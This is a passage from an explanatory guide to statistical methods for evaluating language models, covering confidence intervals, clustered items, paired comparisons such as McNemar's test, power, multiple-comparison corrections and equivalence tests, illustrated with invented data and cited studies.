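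A *Bayesian beta interval* starts from a prior assumption, usually that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With that prior, after c right answers out of n, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution, Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c), which for A is Beta(151, 51). The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, provided the reader accepts the prior.

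The Wilson, exact and beta intervals require right-or-wrong scores and independent items with one trial each. The bootstrap, which resamples the items, also handles fractional scores, but it needs enough items for the sample to represent the population well.

| Method | A overall (150 of 200) | B in Yoruba (3 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.0 to 81.0 | 1.6 to 58.4 |
| Wilson | 68.6 to 80.5 | 10.8 to 60.3 |
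| Exact binomial | 68.4 to 80.8 | 6.7 to 65.2 |
| Bayesian beta | 68.6 to 80.5 | 10.9 to 61.0 |
| Bootstrap | 69.0 to 81.0 | 0 to 60 |

*Invented data: 95% intervals in percent.*

The choice of method hardly matters with 200 items, but with ten, the lower limits range from 0% to 10.9%. The bootstrap gives the limit of 0%, which is impossible because the system answered three Yoruba questions correctly.

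### How often the intervals miss

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated benchmarks, where they knew the true accuracy. (CLT stands for central limit theorem.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in all, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy.

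With 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. The bootstrap interval also contained it too rarely, even with 10,000 resamples. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size, while the exact interval's coverage was too high. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which take a few lines of code to compute.

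Bowyer and colleagues call the failure of the normal and bootstrap intervals "fairly catastrophic". That is strong language for an average shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 items, but coverage can be much worse in individual cases. A system with a true accuracy of 95% will get every item right in 36% of runs of a 20-item test. Each time, the normal interval shrinks to a single point at 100% and misses the true accuracy, so its real coverage is about 64%. They found such collapsed intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. With a true accuracy of 75% and 200 items, by contrast, the normal interval covers the true accuracy about 94% of the time and the Wilson interval about 96%.

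The simulation favours the Bayesian method because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When the researchers tried true accuracies bunched around 17%, 50% and 83%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, though this faded quickly as the number of items grew. An interval that is too wide is usually safer than one that is too narrow. The Wilson interval has no prior and still did well, so it is a good default for right-or-wrong scores.

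### Where the normal interval still works

Miller (2024) recommends the normal interval as standard and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the metric is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues accept normal methods for benchmarks with thousands of items but give no minimum number, since it depends on the case. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. In practice, a few hundred independent items and a score well away from 0% and 100% are enough for the normal interval.

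The normal interval also has an advantage that the Wilson and exact intervals lack, which is that it handles partial credit. Miller gives the general formula

SE = √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)) / √n

where sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average. With right-or-wrong scores this is almost identical to √(p(1 − p)/n), but with partial credit the two can differ a lot. If a system earned exactly 0.75 on each of 200 items, the right-or-wrong formula would still give 3.06 points, although the scores don't vary at all. Miller found this mistake in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, which used the right-or-wrong formula for fractional scores too and so tended to make their intervals too wide.

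Some metrics, such as F1, aren't averages of item scores. F1 combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow on small benchmarks, and they recommend a Bayesian interval there as well. On a large benchmark, the bootstrap is a reasonable choice.

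### Several trials per item

One trial on each of 200 items gives A a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 per item. Suppose that further trials show that 0.1275 of this is variance between items and 0.06 is variance within items. With K trials on each of n items, the standard errors are

generalized accuracy: √((between + within/K) / n)

benchmark accuracy: √((within/K) / n)

| Trials per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
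|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.06 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 2.81 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 2.64 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 2.52 | 0 |

*Invented data: standard errors in percentage points for system A, with 200 items.*

Running five trials per item more than halves the standard error for benchmark accuracy, but reduces the standard error for generalized accuracy by only 14%. Running the same 1,000 trials on 1,000 different items would reduce the latter to 1.37 points. More items are therefore better for anyone who wants to generalise, but they often don't exist, because an expert has to write each one, while another trial takes only computing time.

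Extra trials help more when a larger share of the variance is within items. Miller works through a benchmark where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, which puts two thirds of the variance within items. Two trials per item then cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. For A, only 32% of the variance is within items, so even unlimited trials would cut it by only that much. Two tests with the same average score can also differ in how much of their variance is within items. Keller and colleagues found that a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another, so repeating trials would help more on the fallacy task.

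Estimating the split requires at least two trials per item. If a model succeeds on a share pᵢ of an item's K trials, the variance within that item is estimated as pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × K/(K − 1), and the average over items estimates the within part. The between part is the variance of the item averages minus within/K. The subtraction removes the differences that luck creates between item averages even when the items are equally hard. With five trials, A's item averages would have a variance of about 0.1395, and subtracting 0.06/5 leaves 0.1275. Wang tested this on comparisons between models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. Without the subtraction, his estimates of the between part were off by about 70%, and using more problems did not reduce the error.

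The analyst can compute an interval for generalized accuracy without a split, by averaging each item's trials and putting the 200 averages into Miller's general formula. Treating all 1,000 trials as independent would wrongly give A a standard error of 1.37 points, about half the correct 2.64. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole items, keeping each item's trials together.

For benchmark accuracy, some evaluators run the whole benchmark several times and use the standard deviation of the overall scores. This method estimates the right quantity, but imprecisely. Wang simulated 100 items with five trials each and found that its estimate of the variance had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the item-level results. The estimate from overall scores is typically off by about 70%, and the item-level estimate by about 3%. However, the item-level method assumes that luck on one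 item is independent of luck on the others. If a fault on the provider's side lowered scores across a whole run, only the spread of the overall scores would reflect it.

### Lowering the temperature

Miller argues against setting the temperature to zero to make a score more precise. He gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a system's chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across items. At temperature zero, the system always succeeds on items where its chance was above 50% and always fails on items where it was below 50%. The variance within items disappears, but the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays the same with one trial per item. The score is no more precise than before, and adding trials can no longer improve it. Wang found a similar pattern when he compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Most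 of the noise came from the choice of questions at temperature 0.2 and from inconsistent answers at 0.8, but the total was similar.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview at two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The model solved 31.4% of them at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, and the standard deviation between runs was one percentage point at both. An evaluator should therefore use the temperature that users will use.

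### Measurements of noise from runs and prompts

The same study is the largest of its kind, with 60,000 attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each with two sets of supporting software and two temperatures, and ran the whole benchmark ten times for every combination. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points from single runs may be noise.

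These ranges show only the noise that matters for benchmark accuracy. Qwen3-32B, for example, averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. For generalized accuracy, the standard error of a single run is √(0.239 × 0.761/500), or 1.9 points, so inconsistency between runs accounts for roughly half of the variance and the choice of tasks for the rest. Ten runs are too few to estimate that share precisely, but the spread between runs clearly leaves out a large part of the uncertainty.

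On very small benchmarks, the choice of problems can add far more uncertainty than the random seed. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores averaged over 32 answers per problem and repeats the evaluation with three random seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 to 0.8 points on 83 problems from one mathematics competition and 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 from a harder one. The paper therefore treats differences of a point or less on the 30 problems as noise. That is right for those 30 problems, but the same figures imply a standard error of about 6 to 8 points when a single score is used to estimate performance on competition mathematics in general. Nearly all of that error comes from the choice of problems.

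Prompt wording is the third source of variance, and more items or trials don't reduce the variance it adds when every item uses the same wording. Suppose that changing the wording moves A's overall score with a standard deviation of two points. A's standard error for performance across wordings is then √(3.06² + 2²), or 3.7 points, and adding items can't bring it below two. Using each of five wordings for 40 of the items reduces it to 3.2 points with no extra trials. The wordings must all pose the same task, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* requires them to keep the same content, answer format and scoring. It also separates wording from choices such as temperature and scoring method, whose effects don't average out within one design. An evaluator should show how the score changes under each reasonable choice instead of including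 these effects in the interval.

An evaluator has to run each wording more than once to separate the effect of wording from the model's inconsistency between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) used several versions of each item but ran each version once, so it presents its figure for prompts as an upper limit. The effect of wording also varies from one measure to another, so evaluators have to measure it on their own test. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of a model's ideas, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas it produced. Repeated sampling from the same model and prompt explained 11% and 34%, respectively.

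### Items that share a source

So far the 200 items have been separate questions. When items come in clusters, such as questions about one passage, Miller's clustered standard error adds a term to the simple one:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j from the same cluster. If a system gets both items right or both wrong, the product is positive and the standard error grows. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel and the formula gives the simple standard error.

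Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Simple | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

*Standard errors in percentage points, from Miller.*

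DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H is also a reading test, but it has only three or four questions per passage, so adjusting for shared passages barely matters.

When all clusters are the same size, the clustered variance is approximately the simple variance multiplied by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. Suppose A's 200 items were five questions on each of 40 passages, with ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 items give about the same precision as 91 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.06 to 4.54 points, and the interval widens to between 66.1% and 83.9%.

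A group of similar items is not always a cluster in this sense. The invented data contain four languages, and A's scores differ a lot between them, but the evaluator chose those languages and the number of items in each. If a repeat of the evaluation would again have 120 English items, 50 Spanish and so on, the differences between languages add no uncertainty. Calculating the variance separately for each language lowers A's standard error slightly, to 3.01 points. In MGSM, which translates each question into several languages, each cluster is a question in all its translations.

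Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows what happens if an analyst confuses the two. He grouped the MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty, then simulated benchmarks that each took all their problems from 12 randomly chosen groups. Simple intervals covered the true score only 58% of the time, and the design effect seemed to explain why. But when every simulated benchmark had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, coverage rose to 99%, so the groups had mattered only because the mix varied between benchmarks.

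### Benchmarks with very few clusters

The formula for clustered standard errors needs a reasonable number of clusters because it estimates the variation between clusters from those in the data. Qiu tested how badly the formula can fail with few clusters, using GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and produces many variants by changing details such as the numbers. He kept the number of problems at 100, varied the number of templates they came from, and used answers from one small mathematics model.

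| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, simple interval | Coverage, bootstrap by template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

*Results from Qiu for 100 problems; standard deviations in percentage points, coverage of 95% intervals.*

The bootstrap by template draws whole templates instead of single problems. This helps a great deal, but with ten templates the interval still misses the true score three times as often as it should.

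Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.04. Yet scores on 40 tasks from two projects had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random. Intervals from a bootstrap by project contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because every resample of a single project is identical.

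Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation from other data. For GSM-Symbolic, he estimated it at 0.74 from 15 separate questions. With ten templates of ten variants each, this gives a design effect of 7.7, which raises the simple standard error from about 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the measured spread. For SWE-bench, he used the public results of ten earlier systems. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated versions of both benchmarks. The method failed for pass@16, where coverage fell as low as 76%, so it is safe only for average accuracy. The correlation of 0.74 may also differ for a stronger model.

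Another option for small clustered benchmarks is Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian hierarchical model, in which each passage has its own success rate. In their simulations it was the only method with correct coverage at every size, and Miller's clustered interval was too narrow on small samples. The simulated data again matched the model's assumptions, so coverage may be less accurate on real data. The same model can handle several trials per item on a small benchmark, with items replacing passages and trials replacing questions. With only one or two clusters, the width of the interval would depend mostly on the prior, so the evaluator needs either results from elsewhere, as Qiu used, or more passages.

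## Testing whether one system scores higher than another

In the invented data, System A's 95% interval runs from 69.0% to 81.0%, and System B's runs from 75.6% to 86.4%. To judge whether B is really better, an analyst needs an interval for the six-point gap between them. The width of that interval depends on whether the analysis uses the fact that both systems answered the same 200 items.

### Comparing item by item

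If A and B had each answered a separate set of 200 items, the sampling errors in their scores would be independent, so the variance of the gap would be the sum of the two scores' variances. The standard error of the gap would be √(3.06² + 2.77²) = 4.13 points, which gives a z-score of 1.45 and a p-value of about 0.15.

But a batch of hard items lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them much the same. A *paired comparison* takes advantage of this by subtracting A's score from B's on every item. The difference is +1 on B's 24 wins, −1 on A's 12 and 0 on every other item. Statisticians call the 36 items where the systems differ *discordant*. If they make up a share p_d of the n items and the gap is d, the standard error is

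SE = √((p_d − d²) / n)

For the invented data, this standard error is √((0.18 − 0.0036) / 200), or 2.97 points. The z-score rises to 2.02, the p-value falls to about 0.04, and the 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.2 to 11.8 points.

Miller also gives a version for readers who have only summary figures:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two systems' item scores. Here r is 0.49, and pairing removes 48% of the variance, about as much as nearly doubling the number of items would. Since it costs nothing, Miller asks developers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

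The benefit of pairing depends on how alike the systems are. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compare models with compressed copies of themselves. They calculate that the unpaired standard error would be about 2.2 times too large when accuracy is near 50% and only one of the two models is right on 10% of items. Pairing helped much less in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), which compares six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. There, pairing reduced the standard error of a typical gap from about 1.6 points to 1.3. Analysts who have only the two published percentages must use the unpaired formula, which is usually too cautious.

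### Why overlapping intervals mislead

The separate 95% intervals of A and B overlap unless the gap between the scores exceeds 1.96 × (3.06 + 2.77), or 11.4 points. An unpaired test needs a gap of only 8.1 points for significance, because independent errors partly cancel, and a paired test needs only 5.8. B's six-point lead is therefore significant in the paired test, even though the two intervals overlap by more than five points.

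Overlapping intervals also aren't evidence that the two systems are equally good. The interval for the gap between them reaches 11.8 points, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for B.

Counting wins across benchmarks is also unreliable. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one system wins two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses the third by 2.5. Only the loss is statistically significant, because the third benchmark has 5,000 independent questions, while one of the others has 164 questions and the other has 250 clusters of questions.

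### Four paired tests

*McNemar's test*, published in 1947, uses only the discordant items. If A and B are equally good, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either system, like a fair coin toss. The exact version calculates the probability that 36 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 24, which is 0.065. An approximate version divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, so z = 12/√36 = 2 and p = 0.046.

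A *permutation test* works for any kind of score. The analyst swaps A's and B's scores on each item with probability one half, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. If the systems were interchangeable, swapping their scores would not change the distribution of the gap, so the p-value is the share of repetitions with a gap at least as large as the real one. For right-or-wrong scores, this is equivalent to tossing a coin for each discordant item, and the result matches the exact McNemar test apart from a little random error.

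The *paired bootstrap* resamples items as described for single scores, but keeps both systems' scores on an item together. It gives an interval for the gap. To get a p-value, the analyst shifts all the differences so that they average zero, then counts how often resampling produces a gap of six points or more.

A *paired t-test* divides the average difference by its standard error, as in the z-score above, and adjusts slightly for uncertainty in that standard error.

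| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Unpaired z-test | 0.15 |
| Paired z-test | 0.043 |
| Paired t-test | 0.045 |
| McNemar, approximate | 0.046 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.047 |
| McNemar, exact, or permutation | 0.065 |
| McNemar, approximate with continuity correction | 0.067 |

*Invented data: two-sided p-values for the same six-point gap.*

### When valid tests fall on both sides of 0.05

All the paired tests in the table are in common use, but an evaluator could make the result significant or not by choosing between them. The results differ because discordant items come in whole numbers. With 36 of them, a split of 12 to 24 or more uneven happens by chance 6.5% of the time, and the next possible split, 11 to 25 or more uneven, happens 2.9% of the time. No cut-off gives a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. The exact test keeps the rate at or below 5%, so it rejects only when the split is at least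 as uneven as 11 to 25, and its actual false alarm rate is 2.9%.

The *mid-p* version is a compromise that subtracts the probability of the observed split, here 0.018, from the exact p-value of 0.065. This makes it slightly too lenient for some numbers of discordant items and too strict for others. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The approximate test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. The exact test's rate stayed below 3.7% in every scenario, so it missed more real differences than necessary. The paper advises against ever reporting the exact test or the continuity-corrected one. Some software still uses both. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a package that uses the exact test for fewer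 than 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected test otherwise.

Mid-p is a good default, but an evaluator has to choose it before seeing the results. The same is true of a one-sided test, which tests only whether B is better and halves the exact p-value to 0.033. Switching to a one-sided test after seeing B ahead halves the p-value without justification. Kübler and colleagues use one-sided tests legitimately, because they set out to detect only whether compression makes a model worse.

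The counts are the most informative part of the result. B won 24 discordant items and A won 12, so B leads by 6 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 11.8 and a mid-p value of 0.047. The evidence favours B but is weak. Every paired test in the table would have given a p-value below 0.05 if A had failed on one of its 12 wins, and above 0.05 if B had failed on one of its 24.

### Choosing a test

| Data | Suitable method |
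|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong scores, one trial per item | McNemar mid-p, with an interval for the gap |
| Partial credit or averages over several trials, up to a few hundred items | Permutation test, with a paired bootstrap interval |
| The same kinds of score, many hundreds of items | Paired t-test |
| A metric that isn't an average of item scores, such as F1 | Permutation test or paired bootstrap |
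| Items in clusters | Clustered standard error of the differences, or a bootstrap of whole clusters |
| Different items, or only published totals | Unpaired test |

When each item has several trials, the analyst should average them before taking differences. McNemar's test requires turning fractional scores into wins and losses, which loses information. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, a permutation test on the original scores worked better. Clustering matters for differences as well as for single scores, because one system may handle a whole passage better than the other.

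### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose B's true lead is δ. The observed lead will vary around δ from one evaluation to the next, and it counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. It lands higher than 0.84 standard errors below its average 80% of the time. For 80% power, then, δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Putting in the formula for the standard error, squaring and rearranging gives

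n = 7.85 × (p_d − δ²) / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. If 18% of items are discordant, as in the invented data, detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,560 items. For a fixed number of items, the analyst can ignore the small δ² in the brackets, so 200 items can detect about 2.80 × √(0.18/200) = 8.4 points. If B's true lead is six points, a 200-item evaluation will find it significant only about half the time.

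| True gap | 10% discordant | 18% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 | 14,100 | 23,500 |
| 3 points | 864 | 1,560 | 2,610 |
| 6 points | 210 | 385 | 646 |

*Items needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level.*

Running several trials per item reduces the discordance that comes from inconsistent answers. In an example with 198 items, Miller calculates that going from one trial per item to ten cuts the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example assumes very inconsistent systems, so the gain will often be smaller.

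An evaluator has to estimate the discordant share before running the test. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests taking it from a practice set or from earlier systems. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, agreement between pairs of systems on the practice questions had a correlation of 0.99 with their agreement on the real ones. The paper also recommends simulation, which works for any test and metric. The evaluator assumes a gap and an agreement rate, generates thousands of artificial data sets, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction.

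Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 200 items and 18% discordance, a gap must be at least about six points to reach significance. If the true gap is three points, every significant result in the right direction will therefore show a gap at least about twice the true one. A few significant results will favour the worse system. When developers publish only their significant results, readers see the exaggerated gaps.

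### Power in published comparisons

Card and colleagues examined 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers that predated chat models and used GLUE, then a standard set of language-understanding tests. They predicted that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. On MRPC, a GLUE test with 1,725 items, a system would have needed to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 points for 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points.

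Larger benchmarks have since helped, but they are still often too small to reliably detect the small gaps near the top of a ranking. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the paired calculation to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and finds that 11 of 40 pairwise rankings fall short of the usual target of 80% power. Among the top ten systems on MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs fall short even with 12,032 questions, because at 18% discordance the smallest gap that many questions can reliably detect is about 1.1 points.

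The shortfall is worse where a language model grades the answers. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), the smallest difference such benchmarks can detect ranges from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28. In its audit of 628 papers, 46% to 67% reported uncertainty of some kind. Bean and colleagues found that 16% of benchmark papers up to 2024 did so, but the two reviews cover different kinds of paper and use different definitions, so the gap doesn't establish that reporting has improved.

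Safety tests have a similar problem because failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) estimates that eight test suites have between 15% and 59% power to detect a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. It calculates that 80% power requires about 3,679 prompts per system in a one-sided test, assuming the two systems' failures are unrelated. If both systems answer the same prompts and the safer one fails only where the other also fails, the paired formula gives about 1,230.

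### Comparing many systems

Comparing every pair of four systems takes six tests, and each test at the 5% level adds another chance of a false alarm. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests. If the four systems were equally good and the six tests were independent, this rate would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good systems 2,000 times with 400 shared questions and found a rate of 19.2%. The rate was below 26% because the tests overlap, so a lucky run for one system affects all three of its comparisons.

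The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the simulation it reduced the family-wise error rate to 4.2%. *Holm's procedure* gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni instead. With m tests, the analyst

1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
2. compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on;
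3. stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and claims only the differences before it.

The *false discovery rate* is a less strict standard. It is the expected share of false alarms among the differences the analyst claims, with the share counted as zero when the analyst claims none. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits it to 5% by sorting the p-values in the same way and comparing the one in position k with 0.05 × k/m. The analyst finds the last p-value that meets its threshold, then claims the corresponding difference and all those before it, even if some of their p-values missed their own thresholds.

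Suppose that two more invented systems, C and D, join A and B.

| Position | Pair | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and D | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | B and D | 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | A and D | 0.026 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | A and C | 0.030 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | A and B | 0.047 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | B and C | 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

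*Invented p-values for six comparisons among four systems.*

Without a correction, five differences are significant. Holm's procedure stops at the third-smallest p-value, so only two remain significant. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four, because the fourth p-value meets its threshold and the third therefore also counts as significant, even though it narrowly missed its own threshold. B's lead over A is no longer significant under either correction.

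Holm suits a public claim that one system beats another, where a single false claim does damage. Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening, such as trying 50 prompts to find a few worth testing again. Its guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. Comparisons between pairs of systems that overlap, such as A with B and A with C, don't always meet these conditions.

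On the MMLU-Pro questions, Mandujano Reyes found significant differences in 5 of 15 pairs of systems before correcting for multiple comparisons and in 3 afterwards. Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether any of the systems differ, for example with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the variation between systems with the variation left after allowing for each question's difficulty. The overall test is a useful summary, but Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate without it.

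A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison made, not only those in the final chart. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, an older knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Readers of the chart are likely to compare the eight neighbouring pairs, but a ranking of nine models implies 36 comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Such ties occur because Holm's method never gives a comparison a lower adjusted p-value than one with a smaller uncorrected p-value. The finding is fragile because Chandrahas lacked item-level results and had to use unpaired tests. The normal formula gives uncorrected p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for the three gaps, so paired tests might well have found them significant.

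Correcting for multiple tests can also overturn a paper's headline result. Kübler and colleagues report that their method can confidently detect a loss of 0.3 points, based on a p-value of 0.025 for a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model. That model was one of 17 variants they tested. If either the Holm or the Benjamini–Hochberg correction is applied to all 17 p-values from their main test, this result is no longer significant, but the same six others still are, including a loss of 0.6 points.

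In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) trained four models on Arabic poetry and tested them on 150 Egyptian idioms. The average gain was 2.3 points (p = 0.021), but the paper discusses at least eight such averages, and this one would not be significant after correcting for them. One model gained 10.0, 8.0 and 2.7 points under three different shuffles of the answer options, and only the first gain was significant (p = 0.008). Gains of 10 and 8 points are hardly different, so these results don't show that the training worked under one shuffle and failed under another.

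Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small differences much harder to detect when there are many systems. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 models, which make 666 pairs, using 100 observations each. Correction raises the smallest effect it can detect with 80% power from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations, and getting back to 0.28 would take about three times as many observations. It is often better to choose a few comparisons in advance, such as a new system against its predecessor and its closest rival.

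### Claims that a system is no worse

Developers often want to show that a cheaper or compressed model performs as well as the original. A non-significant difference is poor evidence for this, since the test may lack power. Suppose A and B had tied, with 18 discordant items in each direction. The standard error would be 3.0 points and the 90% interval would run from −4.9 to 4.9, so a real loss of four points would be quite possible.

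An *equivalence test* assumes that two systems differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, and then tests whether the true difference lies within it in both directions. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each direction gets its own test at the 5% level. In the tied example, the evaluator could claim equivalence within 5 points but not within 3. A *non-inferiority test* checks only that the new system isn't worse by more than the margin, however much better it may be.

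For 80% power when the systems are truly equal and the margin is m, the number of items is

non-inferiority: n = 6.18 × p_d / m²

equivalence: n = 8.56 × p_d / m²

With 18% discordance and a three-point margin, a non-inferiority test needs about 1,240 items and an equivalence test about 1,710. Halving the margin quadruples these numbers. A non-inferiority test also needs four times as many items if the new system is truly worse by half the margin.

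In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or public item-level results for the tasks behind the claim. Singh also tabulates required sample sizes, such as 2,164 items for MMLU with a two-point margin. These sizes are based on a factor of 6.18, which gives 80% power for non-inferiority but only 60% for two-sided equivalence, because an equivalence test can fail on either side. An equivalence test on MMLU with the same margin needs about 3,000 items for 80% power.

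Two models with the same accuracy can get different items right. Across 1,707 comparisons of models with compressed versions, Singh found that the median share of discordant items was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the two versions got different items right. Some change is normal even without compression. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model at temperature zero, 1.3% of its item scores changed. A company replacing a model that its customers rely on should therefore look at the discordant items as well as the difference in accuracy.

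### Reporting more than a yes or no

Nearly identical results can lead to contrary conclusions if they fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. With enough items, even a gap of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant, though few users would notice it. Readers learn more from the gap in points, its interval and B's share of the discordant items (24 of 36, or 67%) than from whether the gap is significant.

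Bayesian methods give the probability that one system is better than the other, which is what most people want to know. If we assume beforehand that every share of discordant wins is equally likely, a 24 to 12 split in B's favour gives a 97.6% probability that B is better. The normal approximation gives about an 84% probability that B leads by at least three points, which is more relevant to a company that would switch systems only for a lead of that size.

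These probabilities depend on the prior. Suppose an evaluator expected, based on earlier releases, that gaps would have a standard deviation of three points around zero. The same data would then give a 92% probability that B is better, and the best estimate of its lead would shrink from six points to three. This correction is useful when large gaps are rare, but evaluators could choose a prior that favours the system they prefer, so it helps to publish the result under more than one prior.

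Thresholds are still useful when someone must make the same decision many times. An automated check that runs after every software update needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, and a fixed threshold limits how often it raises a false one. For a one-off choice between A and B, the price of each system and the consequences of a wrong choice matter more than whether the p-value is below 0.05. If the systems cost the same and switching is easy, B is the better bet even on weak evidence, provided that the items reflect how people will use it.

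## Breaking results down by type of item or user

B scored higher than A overall but lower in Swahili, so its overall lead is of little use to a Swahili speaker. A *subgroup breakdown* gives results separately for parts of the data, such as a language, a topic, a difficulty level or a group of users. It can reveal a failure that isn't visible in the overall score, but because each part has fewer items than the whole, it can also lead readers to mistake noise for a real result.

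### The case for granular reporting

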